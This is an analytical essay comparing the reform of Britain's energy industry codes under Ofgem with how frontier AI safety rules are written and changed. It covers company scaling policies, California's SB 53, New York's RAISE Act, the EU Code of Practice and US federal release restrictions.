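| 2 | Electricity commercial code | RECCo | Ofgem has invited it to submit a licensing assessment |
| 2 | Gas network code | Xoserve, with Encodar (as the Joint Office of Gas Transporters) and Talan | Ofgem has invited them to submit a licensing assessment |
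| 3 | Electricity technical code; Smart Energy Code | Still to be chosen | The existing panels carry on |

The first phase is running late. In March Ofgem planned for it to go live from November and wanted both code managers in place by the end of the year. By September it was promising only the first manager by year-end. On 4 December it was aiming to appoint RECCo within the month.

The panel of the Balancing and Settlement Code therefore still votes on changes. Ofgem approved postponing the panel's elections and extended members' terms by up to six months, to the end of March 2027. If the reform is delayed further, the code requires the elections to go ahead. Some other codes will keep their existing arrangements for several years.

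Parts of the reform already apply. The priority rules that Ofgem wrote into eleven codes have been in force since May. The energy secretary set the standard conditions of the code manager licence the same month, but they won't apply to anyone until a licence starts. Ofgem has published a common template for the text on modifications and forums and is adapting it for each code.

The first code managers must have a delivery plan in place by 31 March 2027, and Ofgem doesn't expect to write its permanent performance framework into the codes before 2028. Until the reform produces results, arguments about it have to rest on its design and on how the old system worked.

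### How Ofgem chooses a code manager

Ofgem has made rules for selecting candidates with or without a competition, and Ofgem (2026) settled the details of the competitive route in March. But none of the candidates in the table came through a competition. According to HSF Kramer, Ofgem chose the non-competitive route for Elexon and RECCo in March 2025. For the second phase, it first asked anyone interested to come forward. Ofgem's *Determination of the basis of selection of code manager candidates* then confirmed that it would use the non-competitive route again.

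A candidate chosen this way submits an assessment form. If Ofgem is satisfied, it publishes a notice proposing to grant the licence and invites comments, as it did for Elexon in *Notice under section 5(8) of the Code Manager Selection Regulations 2024* (2025). The candidate then plans and carries out the move to the new arrangements, while Ofgem checks progress against agreed milestones. Ofgem's *Cover letter for consultation to modify the code manager licences* (2026), sent to Elexon and RECCo in September, made both licences depend on completing this stage.

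Critics could fairly ask how much will change if the old administrators become the new managers. Elexon already administers the Balancing and Settlement Code, and RECCo runs the Retail Energy Code. Xoserve runs the central computer system for gas, and the Joint Office administers the main gas code. Without a competition, Ofgem cannot compare bids to see whether another organisation would have done the job better or for less.

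The case for the incumbents is that very few people in Britain know the codes, and many of them work for these organisations. Replacing Elexon would also have meant a handover in the middle of the move to half-hourly settlement. For the electricity commercial code, however, Ofgem's candidate is RECCo, rather than Electralink or the National Energy System Operator, which run the two codes that will merge.

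Ownership is a harder problem. When the government took over the system operator, Elexon needed new owners. Current News' *Elexon ownership changes as NESO established* reported that new licence conditions would require the 13 largest parties to the code to take stakes in Elexon, and that its board would stay independent. Each of these companies pays more than 2% of Elexon's funding. So if Elexon gets its licence, a company owned by the largest firms will replace a panel on which, in 2015, the established companies were a minority. These owners can't expect dividends, since code managers must be non-profit, but control could give them influence over the code, so the rules about the board matter a great deal.

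### Independence from the industry

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Code Manager Standard Licence Conditions* (2026) requires at least half of a code manager's directors to be "sufficiently independent", up from 20% in an earlier version. Non-executive directors serve for three years and can be reappointed. The licence also restricts investments, other business activities, and contracts with suppliers that have a relevant conflict of interest.

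A code manager needs Ofgem's consent to do work outside its licence, and the licence's rules on budgets and performance don't apply to that work. Elexon has several such jobs, including administering payments in a scheme for energy-intensive industries. Ofgem proposed to keep that one outside the licence. It had planned the same for Elexon's management of the Data Integration Platform, a system that half-hourly settlement depends on, but agreed to bring the role under the licence after a few respondents objected that it was already written into the code.

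Ofgem made fewer changes to the boards. It decided that the existing codes, which allow code parties to remove directors of Elexon and RECCo, were compatible with the new licence except for one provision, which lets an Elexon employee chair the board in limited circumstances. Ofgem plans to remove that provision. Most respondents agreed with keeping the existing arrangements, and none pointed to a rule that broke the independence conditions.

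That support is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the likely respondents are code parties, which keep the power to remove directors. That power gives them some hold over directors even if they never use it. But if code parties could not remove the board, it would be accountable only to Ofgem, which also worries some firms. In the consultation on the licence, a few respondents asked for a condition that would make code managers independent of Ofgem. The government and Ofgem replied that the conditions already gave comprehensive protection, and went ahead with minor drafting changes.

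### Who sets the priorities, and who decides?

Under the old system, a change that nobody in the industry wanted to push for could wait for years. Ofgem's response is the Strategic Direction Statement. It published its decision on the first, preliminary statement in August 2025 and consulted on a second in April 2026, with a decision due by the end of the year. Ofgem plans to make the second statement formal for the phase 1 codes when the energy secretary designates them.

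The code manager must ensure that its code develops in line with the statement. It publishes a delivery plan and a budget by 31 March each year, after consulting for at least 21 days. In September Ofgem also proposed a licence condition about energy companies cooperating on the modifications the statement calls for. Together these would put a named organisation in charge of getting a change like P272 done, but they wouldn't reduce what suppliers had to pay for it.

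Firms can still propose modifications, but the code manager controls the process from the start. It can refuse a proposal after assessing it against set criteria and consulting the advisory forum, and it can withdraw one if the proposer stops engaging or blocks progress. The proposer can appeal a final refusal to Ofgem. An outside organisation can also appeal if it is refused the right to propose a change.

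Ofgem originally wanted to limit each proposal to three alternatives. After objections, it replaced the limit with tests. An alternative must address the original problem, clearly improve on the existing code, and lead to a different outcome from the other versions. These tests could allow an alternative like the version of P507 without backdating, which Ofgem approved.

If a change is material, the code manager recommends one version and Ofgem decides. If not, the code manager can decide by itself, as panels did on the self-governance route. Ofgem can still send a report back for more work. The government and Ofgem considered letting Ofgem accept parts of a proposal and reject the rest. Almost nobody supported this, mainly because a partly accepted change might have unassessed effects.

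The forum's vote on modifications is advisory. For the Retail Energy Code, the Association of Meter Operators' *RECCo's Draft Forward Work Plan for 2026–29* describes a move from voting to decisions led by the code manager and supported by open consultation and evidence.

### The advisory forums and the loss of expertise

Each code will have a Stakeholder Advisory Forum with up to two consumer advocates and an independent chair, which most panels lacked in 2015. Members serve for three years and can lose their place if they miss too many meetings. They must declare conflicts of interest on each modification. Members and their employers must each promise that the member will act impartially.

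The employer's promise is a sensible addition to the duty of impartiality that some panel members already had, because a company that has signed it will find it harder to tell its employee how to vote. But outsiders will still rarely know whether a member voted against a change because it was bad or because it would cost the member's employer too much.

A couple of respondents to Ofgem's consultation on the Balancing and Settlement Code worried that the industry's expertise would be lost if, as Ofgem proposed, the code manager took over the panel's decisions other than modifications, especially the technical ones. Ofgem responded that the code manager should decide alone only where the matter is within its expertise and involves little discretion. When a decision requires significant judgement or outside knowledge, the code manager must ask the forum for its views. The code manager and the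 forum can agree to skip this step, except for modifications.

A couple of respondents also asked who would hear complaints against the code manager, because the panel currently hears some appeals against Elexon. Ofgem found a small number of cases in which the code manager would judge its own decision. It decided that in those cases a senior person not involved in the original decision must approve the result, after consulting the forum, and explain any departure from its advice. This protects against careless mistakes more than against mistaken policies, since the senior person works for the same company.

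The loss of expertise will probably be smaller than critics fear, at least in the first phase, because the existing administrators keep their staff, workgroups remain part of the process, and the firms will still supply the figures. This continuity also means the reform will do less to reduce informational capture than to reduce the firms' voting power. An AI safety code would start from a weaker position, because no organisation has spent decades administering one.

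### Ofgem gets a pen

The Energy Act 2023 also gives Ofgem two separate powers to change the codes itself. One is temporary, for putting the reform into effect, and Ofgem has already used it. Ofgem's *Annex B* (2026) sets out the priority rules for the Balancing and Settlement Code, with deletions struck through and additions underlined.

The permanent power lets Ofgem change a designated code outside the normal modification process. The section granting it has been in force since September 2024, but no code had been designated by 4 December 2026, so Ofgem could not yet use it. With this power, Ofgem could avoid a repeat of its review of imbalance charges, which went back to workgroups after Ofgem had settled the policy.

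Ofgem can also direct the companies that run the central computer systems. It must publish a notice of the proposed direction, invite comments, and then explain its decision. This could help with delays like those to Project Nexus, where rewriting the industry code was easier than the rest of the work.

It is unclear how often Ofgem will use the permanent power. It has limited staff, and at the time of the CMA's inquiry it did not want a regular drafting role. But even if Ofgem rarely uses the power, a firm that expects to lose from a change may have less reason to drag out the process, because Ofgem can take over the drafting.

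### Appeals to the CMA

The right to appeal to the CMA will remain, but ministers plan to make new rules for it by the end of 2026. The table compares the order in force since 2014 with the changes the government and Ofgem announced in March.

| | 2014 order | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Codes covered | Most commercial codes, but not the Retail Energy Code | The same codes and the Retail Energy Code |
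| Technical codes | No appeal | No appeal, unless Ofgem changed the code directly |
| Who can appeal | Parties whose interests the decision materially affects, and bodies representing them | The same |
| When Ofgem's agreement rules out an appeal | Ofgem agreed with the panel's majority | Ofgem agreed with the code manager's recommendation |

The Retail Energy Code was accidentally left off the list of codes covered by the right of appeal to the CMA, although the two older retail codes it replaced were on it. Until the new order is in place, firms can challenge decisions on the Retail Energy Code only through judicial review, even if its code manager starts work first.

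The last row of the table may be the most important. Suppose every member of an advisory forum votes against a change, but the code manager recommends it and Ofgem approves it. Under the old rules, a panel's unanimous opposition would have made an appeal possible. Under the new rules, the affected firms could not appeal to the CMA, because Ofgem had agreed with the code manager.

The new rule still stops losing firms from reopening every decision, but the rationale was different when a panel made the recommendation. Ofgem did not choose the panels, so when it agreed with one, two separate bodies had reached the same view. Ofgem chooses the code managers, sets their priorities and judges their performance, so agreement between Ofgem and a code manager will be less surprising and a weaker check.

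The government and Ofgem did tighten the rule in one respect, by requiring a code manager to recommend a single version. They had first proposed that it could recommend several if it thought them equally good, and Ofgem might then have picked any of them without risking an appeal. Under the single-version rule, if Ofgem prefers a version other than the recommended one, as it did with P507, the affected firms can appeal.

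Technical codes caused the most disagreement. More respondents opposed or had doubts about leaving them out of CMA appeals than supported it. Many wanted an appeal on the merits for these codes, and some pointed out that certain codes mix technical and commercial rules. The government and Ofgem answered that the CMA lacked the expertise and staff to hear technical cases regularly, and that setting up another body would delay the whole reform. They admitted that it was inconsistent to let the CMA hear technical cases when Ofgem had made the change directly, but thought the right to challenge a regulator that writes its own rules mattered more than the CMA's lack of technical experience. The business department is reviewing appeals across regulated industries, and the government has promised to keep the question of technical appeals open.

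### Is Ofgem judge and jury?

A few respondents to the licence consultation were concerned about Ofgem's role, and others thought code managers would not get enough oversight. The first worry is understandable, because Ofgem will write the strategy, choose the code managers that carry it out, hear appeals against their refusals and approve the changes they recommend. If a code manager takes too long, Ofgem may be able to write the change itself.

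The defence is that each of these roles has its own check. Ofgem must consult on its strategy and publicly explain its directions to system operators, and its direct changes to codes can be appealed to the CMA. The old arrangement also had a conflict of interest, since firms drafted the rules they had to obey.

That defence is convincing for direct changes, which are probably the ones firms fear most. It is less convincing for ordinary changes, which firms cannot appeal once Ofgem and the code manager agree, even if they think both have the economics wrong. Citizens Advice asked for broader appeal rights and gained the right to appeal against code managers' budgets, but the rules on who can appeal a code decision to the CMA did not change.

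### Budgets, performance and cost

Code managers recover their costs from the firms that use the codes, so customers pay in the end. Nobody can yet check Ofgem's estimate of £25.2 million a year. Elexon and RECCo will use their existing budgets until the end of March 2027. There is no right to appeal those budgets unless the two companies change them.

After that, code parties, Citizens Advice, Citizens Advice Scotland and Consumer Scotland can appeal to Ofgem against individual items in a budget. They can argue, for example, that the code manager did not consult properly, that an amount is manifestly inappropriate, or that it unfairly harms some firms. They must first try to settle the matter with the code manager. Some respondents thought this step would discourage firms from appealing, while Ofgem expects it to prevent unnecessary appeals.

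The Balancing and Settlement Code panel and Ofgem had both rejected a similar appeal scheme, P416. When a few respondents raised this, the government and Ofgem replied that Elexon had no licence at the time and was not directly accountable to Ofgem. They also considered letting Ofgem order a code manager to reconsider its budget without an appeal, but decided that examining budgets would be too great a burden on Ofgem. Firms and consumer bodies therefore have to spot waste themselves. Small firms may have to rely on Citizens Advice because, unlike large firms, they may not have an accountant to spare.

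The licence does not let code managers earn a profit, so Ofgem must rely mainly on scrutiny to keep standards up. It will judge them on seven indicators, including how accessible the code is and whether the manager keeps to its delivery plan. The data will come from ten measurements and three kinds of survey, one of which an independent organisation must run each year. Code managers must also publish their pay policies and reach a minimum acceptable standard.

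Respondents worried that code managers might rush changes to meet a target. Ofgem answered that code managers will estimate the time each change needs themselves, according to its complexity, and that another measurement will record how often Ofgem sends reports back. This should discourage rushing, but a code manager could look punctual by giving generous estimates. Elexon and RECCo will also draft the survey questions, following Ofgem's instructions, and members of the advisory forums will answer some of them. Since code parties sit on the forums, a code manager that pushed through a useful but unpopular change might get worse scores.

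Ofgem can revoke a licence for a serious breach with 30 days' notice, and faster in an emergency. Removing a mediocre code manager is slow, because Ofgem can end a licence without a breach only once five years have passed since the grant and after giving at least five years' notice. One respondent suggested two years, to give Ofgem more flexibility. Ofgem kept five years to give code managers certainty, which helps them hire and invest but makes the threat of replacement fairly weak.

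### A public body instead?

In 2017, Lockwood and colleagues proposed taking the codes away from the industry and giving them to a separate public body. Parliament chose a less radical system. Its code managers are companies, some of them owned by code parties, and the firms they serve fund them.

A public body would remove the awkward question of who owns Elexon. Its staff could also study the whole of a code, not just the parts that somebody wanted to change. Denmark's publicly owned system operator already handles changes to the Danish rules. Britain has had a publicly owned system operator since October 2024, and it administers three of the electricity codes. If Ofgem licenses RECCo for the electricity commercial code, a public body will no longer administer one of those three.

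A public body would still need firms to tell it what changes would cost, so it would be about as vulnerable to informational capture as the industry panels. The slow move to half-hourly settlement under Ofgem's control suggests that it would not get suppliers' computer systems finished any sooner either. It would probably do more to reduce suspicion about who benefits from a rule than to speed up large technical changes.

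The traditional objection to giving the state more control over the rules is that investors would demand higher returns. Lockwood and colleagues counter that local electricity networks' allowed returns fell from 5.55% to 3.76%, but that fall could simply reflect lower interest rates.

The choice of companies is another limit. Ofgem sets the revenues of local networks through separate price controls, which protect them from much of the risk that a code change poses to a generator or a supplier. If investors feared regulators rewriting the codes, the effect would be more likely to show up in generators' financing costs than in those of local networks.

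A better test would compare the financing costs of British generators with those of similar companies abroad, before and after Ofgem starts changing codes directly. Even then, the right to appeal could make a large difference, because investors who can challenge a direct change before the CMA have less to fear from Ofgem's new power, whether Ofgem, a code manager or a public body drafts the rule.

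## Who writes frontier AI safety rules now, and who can change them?

Frontier AI companies have no panel, no code manager and no common rulebook that they must sign up to. In December 2026, each company still writes most of the detailed safety rules for its own models and can change them without a regulator's consent. California makes companies publish these rules and keep to them, the European Union has a common code that companies can choose to sign, and the US federal government has restricted particular models without publishing any rules. The same questions apply to each regime as to the energy codes: who drafts the rules, who approves them, who may change them and how fast, and who enforces them.

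### Company frameworks: the example of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as a set of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea with METR, which evaluates AI models, explains that a main goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because a company that had declared a model unsafe without them would want them ready in time.

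Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed. It does not have to consult its competitors, its customers or any government.

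This is much faster than changing an energy code. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while the P272 workgroup took eight months to reach its first recommendation on a single change.

Most of the five versions made small amendments, but the February one was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to take the recommended measures if others don't. It commits to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, when it clearly leads the field or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a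 model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

Anthropic said it made the changes because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might find it impossible to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

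This explanation clearly suits a company that has just weakened a promise, but it is also the usual argument for a common code. Gemserv made much the same point to the CMA about energy firms. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, cautiously welcomed the rewrite. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not follow in practice. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that Anthropic's new public risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

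Anthropic logs its amendments, so outsiders can check how it has used its power to change its own rules. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished safety tests three days after its own three-month limit. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months, because Anthropic thought frequent testing made the tests less thorough. In May 2025, the same month it put its stricter security standard into effect, it widened the group of insiders that the standard did not have to stop. It argued that the main danger at that level was many people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee.

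Both explanations are plausible, but only people within Anthropic's own governance had to accept them. An energy firm seeking a material change would also have had to persuade Ofgem.

There is also evidence that companies do not always move their thresholds out of reach. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company defines as doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic amended the definition in April and again in July 2026, each time ruling out a looser reading. After July, for example, the threshold no longer covered a case in which AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was steady. Even so, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models"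 and the overall rate of progress.

The day before, Anthropic had said in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The distinction matters because the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report once it covers a model that crosses this threshold, and Anthropic decides when a model does.

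On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that can loosen its rules without permission can also act more cautiously than they require, and can do so in a day, which no energy panel could have done. The weakness is that Anthropic can also end the pause without permission.

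### Britain: tests by agreement

Britain has added little to the company frameworks. At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish such frameworks, but the promise has no legal force. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before and after release. Companies give it access by agreement, and no statute lets it demand access to a model, block a release or order a company to change its framework.

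The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. Britain, which has more than thirty years' experience of approving industry-drafted rules for gas and electricity, had therefore not given any regulator a comparable role in frontier AI.

### California and New York: publish the rules and keep to them

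California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California's *SB 53* requires each large frontier developer to write, implement and publish its own safety framework. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including how the company uses national and international standards, but it sets no minimum level of safety, and no official approves the result. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the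 new version with a justification within 30 days.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the companies' own risk assessments. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, gives as examples of violations a company failing to publish or update its framework and failing to comply with the framework it has published.

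That last provision turns a company's promises into duties, so under SB 53 companies in effect write their own rules. But each framework binds only the company that wrote it, so a competitor's framework, whether strict or weak, doesn't affect a developer unless the market reacts to it. The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum and far less for the leading developers, while Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover.

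The companies can also choose which promises to make legally enforceable. Anthropic says it handles statutory requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy for the risks it considers most important. The Attorney General probably could not enforce a commitment as part of the legal framework if it appears only in the scaling policy, though SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A cautious legal department would put modest commitments in the binding compliance framework and leave the ambitious goals in the voluntary one.

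New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes a similar approach. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which contains no such ban. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

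The New York Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's, it gives the state no power to approve a framework before a company adopts it. Anthropic believes it has influenced this kind of law, and says the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform early AI policy. This resembles the history of the Grid Code, in which a rule that began as the industry's own practice later gained legal force.

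### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union went further by writing a single text for many companies. Its AI Act puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including the large models behind chatbots. The duties are brief and general, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

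Companies took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice but did not control the process. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, appointed independent experts to lead the work. The experts published successive drafts for comment and held separate workshops with the companies that make the models. Nearly 1,000 participants were involved, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In an energy workgroup, by contrast, the firms do the drafting. The EU's approach reduces the risk that companies write the rules to suit themselves, though the experts still depended on the companies for much of what they knew about the newest models.

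The final version of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that it was due in May, ahead of the legal duties that began in August. A delay of about two months is short by the standards of the energy codes. The AI Act had a fixed start date, and it allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the Code was late or inadequate. Ofgem had no such power when Project Nexus was slipping.

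The Commission and a board of the member states approved the Code as adequate, but no company has to sign it. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories. Meta refused, claiming that the Code restricted innovation, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. An electricity supplier could not choose which parts of the Balancing and Settlement Code to accept.

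The Code also leaves a lot of drafting to its signatories. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write its own safety and security framework, which covers the risks it will assess and the levels of risk it considers acceptable, and to give the AI Office access to it. Each company therefore still sets most of its own thresholds, following the method in the Code.

### What signing the Code gives a company

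Article 53 of the AI Act grants a "presumption of conformity" to companies that comply with a harmonised standard, but only for the duties that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, before the presumption applies, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Until a harmonised standard is available, Article 53 lets a company rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its duties. Signing the Code does not give a company the presumption, although some commentary says it does.

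A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Following the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office can still decide that the argument is inadequate.

Signing the Code still has practical advantages. The European Commission promises signatories simpler compliance and a lighter administrative burden, and it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have the same obligations but must show by other adequate means that they meet them.

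The process for changing the Code is much looser than the energy process. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice, particularly as standards emerge. The Act gives signatories no right to file a modification and have it voted on, and it sets no timetable. A company that finds a provision unworkable can lobby the AI Office or withdraw its signature. The Commission can update its expectations without waiting for a panel, but a company has less protection from a poorly reasoned change than an energy code party that can appeal to the CMA.

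Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Its powers include requesting technical documents, running its own evaluations and demanding corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Article 101 of the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

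The Commission's powers under the Act apply to the model as well as the paperwork. It can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, without first amending the company's framework. The AI Office can therefore avoid the weakness of Ofgem's old veto, provided it can recognise a dangerous model that complies with its maker's own thresholds.

### Technical standards and their delays

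Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are working together on the standards that could give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Their members are national standards organisations from 34 countries. The Commission asked them for the standards in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards, due by August 2025, would not be ready until 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and took part in the standards work, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. In a later post, Smith describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could participate. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, has handled a case about the transparency of the process and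 the range of experts on the committee. These complaints resemble those about British workgroups, although the main worry in Britain was that too few people attended.

In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces an "exceptional package of measures" intended to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. This will probably produce text faster but leave the final wording to a few people.

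A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Companies had complained that they could not prepare without the technical standards, so the late drafting of those standards helped to delay the law. P272's start date slipped for a similar reason.

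The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) explains that companies can use the standards to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Even if CEN and CENELEC meet their target, a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. Frontier models are handled separately. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule because the Code of Practice stood in for the missing standards.

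### Washington: a power to stop releases, without published rules

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It asked the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a framework for cooperation with AI companies within 60 days. Officials would develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and decide which models counted as "covered". Companies could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing".

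The administration then intervened more forcefully than the order suggested. Later in June it used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. According to Lawfare's October 2026 account, Anthropic could offer it again from 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, reports OpenAI's view that this should not become "the long-term default".

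Two think tanks that usually disagree about regulation reached the same conclusion about these events. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto system of involuntary licensing. The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". It adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

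The administration's legal position is uncertain. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have created compulsory licensing without an existing statutory power or a new law, and that the courts would block an attempt. Export controls rest on statute, which may be why the administration used them. A company could sue, but a lawsuit is a poor remedy when its product may be out of date within months.

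For a regulated company, the American process is almost the opposite of the British energy system. RWE could cite published code objectives when it complained about Ofgem's decisions, but American AI companies have no such objectives to meet. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the American process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approval, PYMNTS reports. The government can stop a release within days, which no panel or regulator could do under the energy codes, but neither the public nor the next company can tell what would have satisfied the government.

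### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace much of this with a statute, and several proposals would also override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill would require the largest developers to have risk-management frameworks and independent audits, and to report serious incidents. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17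 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Anthropic wrote its own bill, which leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticizes the AI companies, considered the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

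Companies in many industries draft legislation for lawmakers, and only Congress could have enacted this text. But the public saw Anthropic's proposal only because somebody leaked it. One advantage of a formal modification process is that a firm's competitors see its proposal and can respond to it.

### Where a regulator can reach the text

The table sets out what a public body can do to a company's safety rules under each regime.

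| Regime | Who drafts | Can a public body approve, reject or rewrite the rules? | Who enforces | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework, such as Anthropic's | The company | No | The company | In use; Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July |
| United Kingdom | The company | No | Nobody; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Legislation promised in 2024; no bill by the end of 2025 |
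| California, SB 53 | The company | No; the state can only require publication and compliance with the published text | Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | No; the state can require publication | Attorney General, with a new oversight office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts for the Code; each signatory for its own framework | The Commission approved the Code as a whole. It does not license each framework, but can demand corrective steps and restrict a model | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
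| European technical standards | CEN and CENELEC committees | The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, which denies it legal effect | Mainly national authorities, for high-risk systems | Late; the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 |
| US federal framework | Federal agencies | No formal power over a company's framework, but the government has restricted individual releases | Commerce Department, through export controls | Reportedly complete, but unpublished |

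None of these regimes lets a regulator reject a company's change to its safety rules before the change takes effect, which is the power Ofgem has used most. Anthropic did not need approval from California, Brussels or Washington to rewrite its policy in February. Under SB 53, a company that materially weakens its compliance framework must explain the change within 30 days, by which time the new version may already apply.

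California's rules are binding but differ from company to company, while the EU Code is a shared text that companies can decline. British energy codes are both shared and compulsory. Some proposals for an industry self-regulatory body would bring frontier AI closer to that combination, but they would give the companies the collective drafting role that Britain is now taking away from its energy firms.

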